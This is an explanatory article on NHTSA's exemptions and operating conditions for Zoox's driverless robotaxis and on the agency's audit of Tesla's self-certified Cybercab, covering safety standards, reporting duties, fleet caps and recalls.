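Zoox asked to carry "a select, invited group of prospective riders" in Foster City, where it is based, and in San Francisco and Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. It hoped to add Austin and Miami later. In its grant letter, NHTSA (2025) approved the three existing areas for a year, subject to 28 conditions. The agency withheld the lists of vehicles and routes, and parts of some conditions, because Zoox claimed they were confidential.

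| | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | The listed cars, with at most 50 running at once until NHTSA had reviewed the first full month | Any other car without separate permission, even one of the same model |
| Places and speeds | Listed roads, up to 25 mph in San Francisco, 40 in Foster City and 45 in Clark County | Austin, Miami or any other area without further permission |
| Weather | Ordinary conditions | Heavy rain, fog or smoke, snow, icy or flooded roads, or wind above 25 mph |
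| Passengers | Members of the public, told of the exemption before boarding | Children under 8, or anyone under 18 without an adult |
| Remote staff | Remote assistance during rides | Remote driving, except for short tasks such as recovering a stranded car |
| Money | Free rides | "Revenue-generating fares", or selling the cars except on terms NHTSA authorised |

A trained remote assistant had to be on duty whenever the cars were running, ready to make any of them stop or pull over. Zoox also needed staff who could go to a stranded car and move it. Each car had to have a seat belt for every seat, a horn audible at 200 feet, and labels inside and out warning that it was exempt from federal standards. Zoox could not change how it operated the cars without NHTSA's permission, and the agency asked for 45 days to consider each request.

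The reporting terms went well beyond the general crash-reporting order:

- Zoox had one business day to report a crash or injury, and five to report a traffic citation, an unexpected lane departure or a car stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes.
- Every month it had to report each car's mileage, along with unplanned help from remote staff, system failures, hard braking and any loss of connection lasting more than 15 seconds.
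- It had to keep video of the events in the monthly report for at least four months and make the cars available for inspection.

NHTSA could change, suspend or revoke the permission at its discretion.

### Where demonstration ends and commerce begins

The statute allows exemptions for "demonstrations" but doesn't make payment part of the definition. Zoox pointed this out in its application, citing a 1995 letter in which NHTSA waived a ban on leasing an exempt vehicle and wrote that section 30114 "imposes no limitations on the agency's exemption authority". Zoox also quoted a January 2025 proposed rule for a national oversight program, AV STEP, in which NHTSA (2025) had considered allowing some commercial operations as long as they did not undermine the exemption's public purpose. The ban on fares therefore looks like a choice by the agency, which had opened the exemption program to American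 vehicles for "non-commercial purposes" only.

NHTSA's restriction was narrow and applied to payment for the ride. Its examples of forbidden revenue were fares "retained by Zoox" and delivery fees, including fees hidden in the price of the goods. This wording seems to allow a fare that Zoox collects but gives away, and perhaps payments from a hotel to have the cars stop at its door, though NHTSA might well have objected to either. The service could otherwise resemble a business. NHTSA described the purpose as demonstrating "a ride-hail service", and a passenger could summon a Zoox car and ride across part of Las Vegas as in a taxi, but for free.

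A free ride is no safer than a paid one in the same car. The conditions that protect passengers most directly, such as those on weather, seat belts and remote staff, would work just as well if Zoox charged a fare. The ban on fares protects passengers only indirectly, because a service that earns nothing is expensive to expand, which tends to keep the number of people exposed small. Zoox, as a subsidiary of Amazon, can bear that cost for longer than a start-up can. The ban also stops a company from using the lighter process to run a permanent business without the public comments and safety findings required for a commercial exemption.

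The weakness of this arrangement is that a company may carry the public long before it seeks revenue and undergoes the fuller safety review. Pedestrians and other drivers share the risk without being asked first. NHTSA expected Zoox to inform them through press releases, FAQs and community outreach.

The exemption's reporting terms probably did more for safety. On 26 August 2025, three weeks after the grant, a Zoox robotaxi made a right turn too wide, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. By 5 December Zoox had identified 62 cases of its cars crossing a lane line unnecessarily, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*. The exemption required Zoox to report unexpected lane departures even when the car hit nothing, which the general crash-reporting order did not. The recall came under the ordinary law on defects, not the exemption.

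Zoox evidently saw free rides as temporary. It applied for a commercial exemption on 22 August 2025, 18 days after the grant, according to NHTSA's notice of the application. Its demonstration permission was due to expire on 4 August 2026, after which it had 15 days to prove that it had exported or destroyed the cars or would keep them off public roads. NHTSA (2026) made the commercial exemption effective on 31 July, four days before the expiry date, and on the same day published the interim rule that lets such exemptions cover vehicles already built. Zoox planned to start charging passengers in Las Vegas the following month, Smart Cities Dive reported.

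## Zoox's second exemption: permission to charge fares

Zoox applied for a commercial exemption on 22 August 2025, less than three weeks after NHTSA let it start giving free rides. NHTSA granted the application in a Federal Register notice (91 FR 48494), and the exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. According to the law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, it was the agency's first Part 555 exemption for an automated passenger vehicle with no manually operated driving controls.

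The exemption removed the federal obstacle to charging fares but did not replace any state permit. Carrier Management reported that Zoox may not sell the cars to the public.

### Eleven months from application to grant

In June 2025, two months before Zoox applied, NHTSA promised to speed up commercial exemptions, and Zoox's application was the first real test of that promise for a passenger car. NHTSA conceded in its announcement that critics had "rightly" complained that the process took years. In a letter to manufacturers that month, it promised to publish fuller application instructions and to write more flexible terms into its grants.

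NHTSA announced the application on 25 September 2025 in *Zoox, Inc.--Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2025), but did not yet ask for comments. It first sent Zoox questions about the car's design, software and operations. Zoox answered in January 2026 and filed more documents later that month, including a rescue sheet, an emergency response guide, training material for first responders and an owner's manual. NHTSA took comments from 11 March to 10 April.

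Zoox waited 343 days for a decision. The public comment period opened after 201 days and lasted 30, and NHTSA took another 112 to decide. Nuro had waited 16 months, and GM's two petitions never got an answer. But NHTSA had an unusual head start with Zoox, because it had been examining the car since September 2022 and its inspectors had already listed the standards the car appeared to breach. A company whose vehicle is new to the agency may wait longer.

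Zoox applied on the ground of equal overall safety. To qualify under the statute, a company must show that compliance with the safety standards would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complies. Zoox doesn't sell its cars, but in its July 2026 guidance NHTSA interprets "sale" to include running vehicles on public roads for commercial purposes, such as paid rides. Without that interpretation, the ground would hardly fit a company that keeps its fleet.

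### What the car lacks

The exemption waives certain requirements in eight standards and leaves the rest of each standard in force. According to Carrier Management, NHTSA concluded that the car is as safe as an equivalent vehicle that meets the waived requirements. That finding applies to the car as a whole, so a strength in one area may offset a weakness in another. The last column of the table gives the argument for waiving each requirement, based on the purpose of the standard and on the arguments NHTSA had accepted for Nuro's R2.

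| Standard | What the car lacks | Why the gap need not make it less safe |
|---|---|---|
| No. 103, defrosting and defogging | A system to clear the windscreen | Nobody steers by looking through the glass, though the sensors must stay clear |
| No. 104, wiping and washing | Wipers | As for No. 103, and limits on driving in bad weather reduce the need |
| No. 108, lighting | Headlamp and signal switches worked by hand or foot | Software operates the lights |
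| No. 111, rear visibility | Mirrors, and a reversing image placed for a driver's eyes | Software can watch every direction at once |
| No. 135, brakes | A brake pedal | Software applies the brakes, and engineers can still measure the stop |
| No. 201, impact with the interior | Probably sun visors | No driver needs shade from glare |
| No. 205, glazing | A windscreen of the required type of glass | Optical clarity matters mostly to a driver, but protection from injury still matters to passengers |
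| No. 208, crash protection | Probably an airbag warning label in its usual place, on the visor | A label elsewhere can warn passengers just as well |

The entries for Nos. 201 and 208 are inferences. NHTSA appears to have excused Zoox from much less than the crash protection that the standards' titles suggest. The agency describes its planned changes to these standards as concerning "sun visors and warning labels", and the papers Zoox filed include an airbag label.

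Of the standards Zoox's car doesn't meet, the glazing standard is the hardest to justify missing on the grounds that the car has no driver. Windscreen glass has to be clear enough to see through, but it also has to avoid cutting people and help keep them inside the car. Without a driver, clarity matters much less, but people still need that protection. To show equal overall safety, Zoox therefore needed evidence that its glass, or the rest of the car, protected them well enough.

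### Brakes as a worked example

Standard No. 135 sets a result that the brakes must achieve and also prescribes how a person must operate them. The result is easy to state. In the basic test, with cold brakes, a car travelling at 100 km/h must stop within 70 metres. For tests at lower speeds, the standard gives a formula, in which *V* is the speed in km/h and *S* the longest permitted distance in metres:

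*S* = 0.10*V* + 0.0060*V*²

The first term allows for the distance the car covers while the brakes take hold, and equals 0.36 seconds of travel at the starting speed. The second is the distance needed to stop at a steady deceleration of about 6.4 metres per second squared, roughly two-thirds of gravitational acceleration. At 100 km/h the terms are 10 and 60 metres.

The standard also requires a foot control, and in this test the driver must press it with 65 to 500 newtons of force. The upper limit, roughly the weight of a 50 kg person, ensures a driver doesn't need exceptional strength to stop the car. The measurement begins when the driver first applies force to the pedal.

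In the Zoox car, software orders the stop, so an engineer can measure from the moment the order goes out and compare the stopping distance with the same 70 metres. The limit on pedal force has no purpose because no leg is involved, but the tyres, the road and the car's weight still affect the distance. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) gives a similar example of what NHTSA can examine, which is whether the car stops in the same distance as one with a pedal, or a shorter one. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, said in an interview published by Carrier Management that Zoox's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle".

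A short stopping distance isn't enough, however, because a brake pedal is also a backup. If the power assistance fails in an ordinary car, the driver can push the pedal harder, and No. 135 still requires the car to stop from 100 km/h within 168 metres. A Zoox has no pedal, so to be equally safe it needs a second way to brake when the first fails. NHTSA suggests in its guidance that applicants describe this backup, the strongest braking the software can command, and the shortest stop the car can make from top speed. Zoox claimed confidentiality for parts of its application, so public commenters could check only a redacted version.

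The standard also doesn't cover the decision to brake. At 45 mph, the highest speed NHTSA allowed during the free rides, the formula permits a stopping distance of about 39 metres. If the software recognises a pedestrian one second late, the car travels another 20 metres, which lengthens the total distance by about half even if the brakes pass the test. The federal standards have never measured reaction time in human-driven cars either. That was left to driver licensing, but a robotaxi has no licence.

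### The limit on what NHTSA can demand

In the grant, NHTSA noted that no performance requirements exist for an automated driving system that replaces a human driver, and that it has "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding on an exemption. Axios, which quoted this passage, took it to mean that exemption decisions must focus on the vehicle, not on how safely it drives overall.

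That is a fair reading, with one qualification. The word "higher" implies a comparison with a car that meets every standard. Such a car could run the same software and, according to Insurance Journal, would need no approval from NHTSA. It would be strange if missing pedals gave the agency power over how a car drives.

NHTSA had used the same reasoning for Nuro, but left open whether it would have to judge the software if a vehicle needed many more exemptions. Zoox needed exemptions from eight standards, while Nuro had needed them from only a few requirements in one, and Zoox's vehicle carried people. NHTSA still did not claim the power to set a driving test. The weakness in its reasoning, raised in GM's petitions, is that a person could take over the compliant car if the software failed, though this safeguard offers very little protection in a robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat.

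The quality of the driving still matters to an application, though. Besides equal safety, NHTSA must find that an exemption serves the public interest. In its guidance, NHTSA suggests that companies support that finding with their software's record, including its mileage, injuries and past crashes. The agency could presumably refuse a company whose cars drove badly. But it has no pass mark, so a company can't know in advance how good its software must be, and a critic can't show that NHTSA demanded too little.

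NHTSA is paying for work on such a measure. On the day it granted the exemption, it announced a three-year, $5 million consortium, run with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, to gather data and speed up the first performance standards for automated vehicles. If the project takes its full three years, it will finish after Zoox's exemption is due to expire.

### The public comments

NHTSA asked for comments on whether to grant the exemption and what terms to attach if it did. It received 120, according to the count on the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026).

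Many supporters based their arguments on the purpose of the standards. The R Street Institute, a think tank, said that rules on pedals, mirrors and wipers assume a human driver and don't define safety objectively. MEMA (2026), which represents vehicle suppliers, made the legal argument that Congress allowed exemptions so that a different but equally safe design need not follow every prescriptive rule. It added that controlled exemptions let companies validate new safety systems in real use. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, said the car meets or exceeds the performance the standards require (Crenshaw, in *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*). The Consumer Technology Association (2026), whose members include technology companies, also backed the application.

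The American Council of the Blind, whose members often cannot drive and depend on others for transport, supported commercial service "under strict federal safety monitoring" in its *Support for Zoox's petition* (2026). Its endorsement was more conditional than the industry's.

Transport unions opposed the application. The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, set out its objections in *Zoox Must Adhere to National Roadway Safety Standards* (2026). After the grant, Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway Safety, told Axios that NHTSA seemed to have "a finger on the scale" in favour of mass deployment and that there was "no evidence yet" that automated vehicles are safe.

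The two sides were largely arguing about different things. The industry's case is about equipment, and it is strong because nobody has explained how a mirror would help a car with no human driver. Chase's complaint is about how the cars drive. NHTSA's response is that it has no requirements to apply there and no authority to demand more, so objections to the driving can influence the conditions of an exemption but are unlikely to defeat an application.

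Even so, Chase has a point about evidence. Zoox had a demonstration fleet of 105 cars at the time of the grant. If each drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover about 3.8 million miles a year. Americans suffer a little over one road death for every 100 million miles driven, so the fleet could run for decades before anyone could say with confidence whether it killed fewer people than human drivers do. At the same daily mileage, 5,000 cars would cover more than 180 million miles a year. Proving that the cars cause fewer deaths therefore requires a large deployment, but critics want the proof before that deployment. Less serious crashes are far more common, so their rates could be compared with those of human drivers much sooner, provided that someone collects the crash reports and the mileage.

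### The Operational Authorization

NHTSA couldn't require a driving test, but the statute lets it grant an exemption on terms it considers appropriate. One term gives Zoox a continuing duty to operate only as an Operational Authorization allows. The authorization is a separate document that NHTSA can replace without reopening the exemption.

Under the July guidance, NHTSA issues the first authorization together with the grant, so the company can start commercial service at once within narrow limits. The company can later ask for new places, new vehicle capabilities or looser terms, and NHTSA answers with a modified authorization. Each version goes into the public docket. The guidance covers any exempted vehicle, but NHTSA wrote it mainly for driverless cars, because their software changes every few weeks or months while an ordinary exemption stays fixed for two years.

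Zoox's conditions, as Baker Donelson and news reports describe them, include the following:

- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times. All remote operators must be in the United States, according to Carrier Management.
- The cars may not operate in adverse weather, or carry children under eight who are travelling alone.
- Zoox must tell NHTSA in advance about major software and hardware releases.
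- Every month it must report events such as lane departures, traffic citations and cases where the ADS disengaged.
- It must report incidents within set deadlines and supply crash data, video and police reports.
- It must publish a map of where the cars operate, Carscoops (2026) reported.
- The fleet must have what Baker Donelson calls a "kill switch", a way to order every vehicle to stop operating if an imminent safety risk appears.

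NHTSA can modify, suspend or revoke the authorization at its discretion.

Many of these terms resemble those for the free rides, and the remote assistants, whom Zoox calls "TeleGuidance tacticians", do the same job under both. As Baker Donelson words it, the rule on children is looser, since children under eight could not take the free rides. The reporting requirements also reflect past problems. Lane departures are on the monthly list, and Zoox had recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were crossing lane lines. Carrier Management reported that Zoox must also tell NHTSA about inappropriate stops on roads. San Francisco had asked for data on that kind of street interference in its comments on GM's petition, but NHTSA never decided the case.

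Before the grant, NHTSA could not ask for better driving than a compliant car's, but now it can monitor the driving every month and shrink or halt the service. In the interview that Carrier Management published, Morrison said the agency still wanted assurance that the software would drive properly, and that the agency could withdraw the exemption over "major safety issues".

If a Zoox car drives badly, NHTSA can respond with a letter, whereas for a Waymo car it can open a defect investigation, whose findings Waymo can contest. According to Baker Donelson, NHTSA has said that it imposed the reporting conditions expressly to collect data for the planned national standard.

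The main drawback is that the public has less say. Anyone could comment on the application and on possible terms, but NHTSA had not yet drafted the terms. Under the guidance, NHTSA discusses the actual terms with the applicant before granting the exemption and aims not to burden the company unduly. The guidance provides for publishing later changes to the terms, but not for consulting anyone besides the company about them. A resident who objects to Zoox's expansion into a neighbourhood can still petition NHTSA to modify or end the exemption, but that takes much longer than the company's request to expand.

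NHTSA also has no benchmark for using its discretion. If the monthly reports show ten lane departures, the agency must decide, without a rule, whether ten is too many for the mileage. An administrator who favours rapid deployment and one who doesn't could lawfully reach opposite conclusions from the same reports.

### A recall three weeks before the grant

In June 2026, while NHTSA was still considering the application, a Zoox robotaxi drove into the scene of a fire in Las Vegas (Tolomia, 2026, *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels*). Zoox reported a safety defect to NHTSA on 8 July. The agency's acknowledgement, *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (NHTSA, 2026), lists 105 affected units, the same number as the whole demonstration fleet. NHTSA announced the exemption on 30 July, 22 days after Zoox's report.

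Zoox's demonstration exemption already barred the cars from driving in heavy smoke, but an ADS can follow that rule only if it detects the smoke and recognizes that it has reached the edge of its ODD. The new authorization's ban on adverse weather could have the same weakness, although Zoox can avoid most storms, unlike building fires, by checking the forecast and keeping the fleet parked. Remote assistants are the natural backup, but they can respond only if the car requests help or they are watching.

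Zoox had also filed its training material for first responders with NHTSA in January. The material tells firefighters how to deal with the car, but it does little to help if the car doesn't recognise a fire.

The ordinary defect law worked reasonably well in this recall. Zoox reported the problem within weeks, while it had only 105 cars, and a software change can reach a whole fleet far faster than owners can bring their cars to a garage. The recall is weaker evidence for the new oversight, because the commercial exemption did not exist yet and any carmaker would have had the same duty to recall. NHTSA evidently did not think the fault was a reason to delay the grant. A sceptic could fairly respond that, after a car drove into a fire scene in June, Zoox still had to prove by the end of July that its cars were safe. NHTSA would probably reply that Zoox had already reported the defect and issued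 a recall, and that the grant would give the agency more control over the cars.

Every car runs the same software, so any software fault is present in all of them. A fleet of 105 cars in a few cities rarely encounters a fire scene, but a fleet of thousands would encounter them regularly, and the incident reports and the power to stop the fleet would then matter much more.

### Cars built before the grant

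The old wording of Part 555 excluded vehicles built before an exemption was granted. Under that wording, Zoox could have charged fares only in cars built after the grant, and its existing cars would have needed another demonstration exemption to stay on the road.

NHTSA removed that limit through an interim final rule published on the same day as the grant. The rule explains that the statute leaves the choice of vehicles to NHTSA's administrator, so the restriction came from the agency's own regulation, not from Congress. The rule took effect immediately, and NHTSA will respond to comments in a final version. The rule also dropped a requirement that companies send three copies of each application. After the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group of carmakers, asked for more time to comment, NHTSA extended the comment period by 30 days.

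The timing suited Zoox, which could turn its 105 cars into a paid service, but the rule will also matter to any other company that builds a fleet before it has an exemption, as Cruise did with its Origins. NHTSA must make the same safety findings no matter when a car was built. Still, a company with hundreds of finished cars in a warehouse can press a regulator to approve them, which is an argument for the old limit. Zoox's cars had at least been driving under federal supervision for a year.

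### A cap of 2,500 and a factory for 10,000

The exemption lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in any 12-month period, or 5,000 over its two years, so the company can't deploy the second year's vehicles early. In June 2025 Zoox opened a plant in California where it eventually plans to build 10,000 robotaxis a year, according to Claims Journal. At that rate the plant would build a year's allowance in three months and all 5,000 vehicles in six.

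NHTSA counts a vehicle towards the cap if a company sells it or builds it for commercial use on public roads. Zoox built the 105 older cars for testing and free rides, so it is unclear from the guidance whether they count, but they would use only about 4% of one year's allowance. The fleet can grow beyond the annual cap because each car keeps its exemption for life. If Zoox kept renewing the exemption and each car lasted five years, the fleet could grow to 12,500.

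To keep building without a gap, Zoox must apply for renewal by 1 June 2028, 60 days before the exemption expires. It will have to say whether it intends to comply with the standards afterwards. Its car was designed never to have a pedal, so the answer depends on whether NHTSA has changed the standards by then. Waymo faces no such deadline or limit on numbers for cars that keep their manual controls. Zoox can get past its cap only if Congress raises it or NHTSA finishes rewriting the rules that made the exemption necessary. NHTSA expects that once it has finished, companies may no longer need exemptions for individual vehicles. The Operational Authorization exists only as a condition of an exemption, so unless the agency creates a replacement, Zoox would then no longer have to file monthly reports or stay under a cap.

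## Tesla's Cybercab: certified by its maker without an exemption

Tesla certified the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, as meeting every applicable federal standard. It never applied for an exemption, so it has no exemption cap on its fleet and no monthly exemption reports to file. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial rides in Austin, Texas, and NHTSA opened an audit of the certification the same day.

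### From a label to paid rides

Tesla's leaders had given mixed signals about whether such a car was legal. In October 2025 its chair, Robyn Denholm, said the Cybercab might need a steering wheel and pedals under the existing rules, according to Supercar Blondie's *Tesla has major obstacle in its way*. Elon Musk, the chief executive, ruled out both on 6 November. NHTSA confirmed that month that Tesla had not applied for an exemption.

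By April 2026, drone footage of Tesla's Texas factory showed Cybercabs carrying the federal compliance label. Tesla attaches this label itself, without outside approval, so it does not show that regulators had cleared the car. Tesla North's *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (2026) reported that Tesla had designed the car to meet "updated" standards that allow for purpose-built driverless vehicles, but the most important rules had not yet been updated. NHTSA had revised its occupant-protection rules in 2022, but in April 2026 the standards still required a brake pedal and mirrors, and the agency did not propose dropping the pedal requirement until June. When it announced the audit in September, NHTSA was still working on eight sets of changes and said existing standards "remain in force" until it finished.

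Musk launched the Cybercab on a small scale, sending dozens of cars onto the streets and holding an event for invited guests, according to Condon (2026) in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*. Electrek's *Tesla Cybercab is already under NHTSA investigation after launch* described the guests as shareholders and friendly influencers, who reportedly had to sign non-disclosure agreements before rides opened more widely through Tesla's app. Tesla charges for the rides, according to WardsAuto. It planned to add the cars to its robotaxi service, which had used only conventional Teslas, in Austin for more than a year and more recently in five other cities in Texas and Florida.

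NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which opened the audit, puts the number of Cybercabs at about 1,000, far more than Tesla had in service the day the audit opened. Tesla had told the agency that it certified the cars to all applicable standards and planned to add vehicles and locations gradually. Condon notes that NHTSA investigates only certifications it believes might break the rules. Morrison, the agency's head, said it supported automated vehicles but had to ensure "that all of our laws are followed".

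### Twenty-one requests and a one-sentence reply

A week later, on 10 September, NHTSA issued its *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026), which legally required Tesla to respond to 21 requests by 30 September. A Tesla officer had to swear that the company had searched diligently and answered completely.

The penalties for failing to answer fully or truthfully run up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. News reports led with the maximum, but a single continuing failure would take more than 13 years to reach it at the daily rate. These fines apply to the answer, not to the certification itself. An individual who falsifies or withholds information can face up to 15 years in prison, which may concern the officer who signs more than the fines do.

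NHTSA asked Tesla to list every standard to which it certified the car and to say whether it relied on physical tests, simulation or engineering analysis for each. It also asked for any evidence that the car does not comply, including tests that Tesla had dismissed as invalid. NHTSA requested details of where the cars run, their operational design domain (ODD) and how Tesla plans to expand. Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026) reports that NHTSA also asked how the cars comply without an exemption.

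Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Rivers (2026) reported on 6 November, in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, that Tesla had replied, but that the public version was one sentence in which Tesla declared the entire file confidential business information.

The public cannot read Tesla's reply to NHTSA. In an earlier audit, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) relied on an exception in the Freedom of Information Act that protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. That is a reasonable basis for withholding test data that a competitor could use, but a much weaker one for withholding a legal argument about what a published regulation means. In 2022, Zoox kept its answers on individual standards secret but published its general method and the precedents it relied on, so outsiders could at least judge its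 reasoning. NHTSA decides whether a claim of confidentiality holds, so parts of Tesla's reply may still become public.

The agency had not announced finding any violation by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026), and the audit was still open in early December.

### The case that the car already complies

Tesla's public position is that the Cybercab meets the rules and therefore needs no exemption, as Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* reports. Tesla has not published its reasons, so anyone assessing them has to work partly from NHTSA's questions. The likely argument runs as follows:

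1. A maker has to certify its vehicle only to the standards that apply to it. Tesla has stated this much, since it told NHTSA that the cars meet all "applicable" standards.
2. A rule about a driver's controls does not apply to a car that no person can drive. This is an inference. NHTSA describes the theory in its tenth request, and Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, calls it the core of Tesla's likely defence. Electrek reported it as Tesla's actual reasoning but quoted no statement from the company.
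3. The car meets every rule that remains. Tesla's certification implies this, but the company has published no test results.
4. The car therefore complies and needs no exemption. Tesla has stated this.

It is undisputed that a maker must meet only the standards that apply to its vehicle, but each standard specifies which vehicles it covers. No. 135, on brakes, covers passenger cars as a class, whoever or whatever drives them. To treat such a standard as inapplicable to the Cybercab, Tesla therefore needs an exception that the text does not contain. NHTSA relied on this coverage in its tenth request, asking Tesla to list anything that the regulations apply to passenger cars but that Tesla thinks does not apply to the Cybercab.

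Tesla could reasonably argue that its certification is consistent with the purpose of the rules. The people who wrote them had never considered a car that drives itself, and a pedal protects nobody if nobody will press it. NHTSA evidently agrees about the pedal, since it is proposing to drop the requirement for such cars. The agency has also interpreted old wording generously before, as it did for hybrid cars in 1999.

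However, NHTSA's 2016 letter to Google counts against Tesla's argument. The agency ruled that the software was the driver but still required a foot control. On that view, the Cybercab's software is its driver, so Tesla cannot argue that the rules refer to nobody.

A court could disagree with the view NHTSA states in an interpretation letter, but the wording of No. 135 would still be a problem in court. The sentence requiring service brakes to be "activated by means of a foot control" specifies a piece of equipment and does not mention a driver. NHTSA quoted it to Tesla in the nineteenth request and added, as Carscoops reported, that a maker cannot certify to that provision without a foot-operated brake.

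Zoox's history supports the same conclusion. Its car lacks much of the same equipment, and Zoox needed an exemption from parts of eight standards before it could charge fares. If those requirements did not apply to a car without a driver's seat, Zoox would have had nothing to be exempt from, and NHTSA would have little reason to spend years rewriting them. Tesla could reply that NHTSA closed its inquiry into Zoox without ruling on the question, and that agencies sometimes amend a rule only to remove doubt. Both points are true, but they show only that nobody has formally decided the question against a manufacturer.

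The argument is stronger for some standards than for others. The table covers five that NHTSA questioned Tesla about in detail. The assessments in the last column are based on the wording of the rules and on what NHTSA told Google.

| Standard | What NHTSA asked about the Cybercab | How far "no person drives it" answers the question |
|---|---|---|
| No. 101, controls and displays | Whether it has the required controls, warning lights and indicators | Quite far, because the rule concerns what a belted driver can reach and see |
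| No. 102, transmission | Whether and how it displays the gear position | Quite far, because the display exists to inform a driver |
| No. 108, lighting | Whether turning a steering wheel cancels the turn signals, and whether there is a manual control for them | Partly. NHTSA was flexible with Google about cancelling but not about the manual control |
| No. 111, rear visibility | Whether it has inside and outside mirrors and a rear-view image | Partly. Nobody needs the mirrors, but the text requires them |
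| No. 135, brakes | How it meets the foot-control rule | Hardly at all |

Tesla has to be right on every row of the table, because a car that breaches a single requirement in any standard does not comply. Breaching the brake rule alone would invalidate the certification.

### Controls that come off

NHTSA's wording suggests Tesla may have another defence. The audit document describes the Cybercab as lacking "permanently attached" manual controls. In the Special Order, the agency asked whether a person can drive the car with temporarily attached controls, whether Tesla relied on such controls to certify the car, and for which standards.

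Under this idea, Tesla would fit the car with a steering wheel and a brake pedal, and it would pass the brake test like any other car. Tesla would then certify the car, remove the controls and send it out to carry passengers.

NHTSA asked Tesla to explain how any such removal would comply with the federal ban on disabling required equipment. It is hard to see how Tesla could. The ban prohibits Tesla from removing the pedal if the car needed it to comply. Otherwise, having once had a pedal doesn't help Tesla's case, and the company would still have to argue that the brake rule does not apply.

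As Carscoops cautions, the questions do not establish that Tesla did any of this. Detachable controls would also have innocent uses, such as moving cars around a factory or recovering one that has stopped in the road. NHTSA nevertheless raised the possibility again in its questions on displays, turn signals and mirrors, each time asking whether the answer changes when temporary controls are in place.

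### What Tesla gains by not asking

An exemption would limit Tesla to 2,500 cars in any 12 months. Tesla told shareholders in July 2026 that its Austin plant could build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, according to WardsAuto, so the plant could reach that limit in about a week. The 1,000 cars that NHTSA counted in September would already be 40% of the limit. Axios reports that Musk's strategy depends on building Cybercabs by the millions, far more than any exemption under current law would allow.

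Tesla also avoids an application like Zoox's, which took 343 days, and the operating terms that came with Zoox's exemption. Because the Cybercab has no exemption, NHTSA has no document in which to restrict it to fair weather or require approval for each new city.

If the Cybercab drives badly, NHTSA has to use its ordinary power over defects. In September a petitioner asked the agency to investigate Tesla robotaxis, both Cybercabs and Model Ys, for allegedly speeding in active school zones, and linked to three videos. On 9 October NHTSA opened a file to decide whether to grant the petition, with four reports and no crashes on record (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)). The alleged fault is in the software, so it would be just as serious in a Model Y, which has a brake pedal. Under an exemption like Zoox's, the agency could have asked for the Cybercabs' speed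 data at once and restricted them while it investigated. The audit of the certification concerns equipment, so it does not cover the alleged speeding.

Timing may be the largest attraction of certifying without an exemption. Axios describes Tesla as betting either that its reading of the rules will hold up or that Washington will change them before the disagreement matters. NHTSA expects to finish its revisions "in the coming months", and Lars Moravy, a Tesla vice-president, told investors that he felt Tesla had "a partner" in the agency. The inquiry into Zoox's certification lasted 29 months. If the Cybercab audit takes about as long, new rules could well be in force before it ends.

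In return, Tesla accepts the risk that every Cybercab it has already built is unlawful, because the cars are lawful only if its certification is correct. Zoox's cars can lawfully operate without a pedal for their entire service lives, even if the rules change, provided that Zoox keeps to the terms of its exemption.

### How the audit could end

NHTSA could accept Tesla's explanation and close the investigation. Stan (2026) points out in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that the dispute is about whether self-certification covers a car without controls that the standards specify. If NHTSA agreed that it does, other companies would have little reason to apply for exemptions, and Zoox could ask why it still has a cap.

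The agency could also close the audit as it did with Zoox, if Tesla applied for an exemption and stopped describing the cars as compliant. Since July 2026, commercial exemptions have been able to cover vehicles built before the grant, so the existing fleet could qualify, but Tesla would then be subject to the cap it set out to avoid.

If NHTSA decides that the cars breach a standard, Tesla must recall them. A software update, which can fix most faults in a robotaxi, could not add a brake pedal. The law allows a maker to repair, replace or refund, but for cars that Tesla owns, the practical result would be taking them off the road. Tesla could ask NHTSA to rule that the breach has no real consequence for safety. That ruling would spare Tesla the recall but would not allow it to put more cars of the same design into service.

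Tesla could also be fined about $27 million for a fleet of 1,000 cars, because the Safety Act treats each vehicle as a separate violation, at roughly $27,000 each. That is modest for a company of Tesla's size, and NHTSA did not fine Zoox. Tesla would also have to show that it used reasonable care in certifying the car, even though NHTSA had published a view contrary to Tesla's a decade earlier and had just exempted a competitor from the same rule.

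Once NHTSA drops the pedal requirement, Tesla could certify new Cybercabs to the revised standard, and the dispute over whether the current requirement applies to the car would lose most of its importance. The change would not affect whether Tesla's certifications of earlier cars were correct. But NHTSA would have little interest in recalling those cars for lacking a pedal it had just declared unnecessary, and Tesla is probably counting on that.

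### Selling the car to private buyers

Moravy said on 21 October that Tesla aimed to deliver Cybercabs to a small group of customers by the end of 2026, to learn about delivery and ownership. EconoTimes reports that he gave no number or price, and that Musk expects Tesla to keep most Cybercabs and use them to provide rides. Musk has promised a price below $30,000. In September, Electrek doubted that the public would be able to buy the car soon, and expected Tesla to sell to fleet owners who would run their own robotaxi services.

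Tesla may sell the Cybercab to the public if its certification is valid. Nuro's and Zoox's commercial exemptions both ruled out such sales, but a self-certified car does not carry that restriction.

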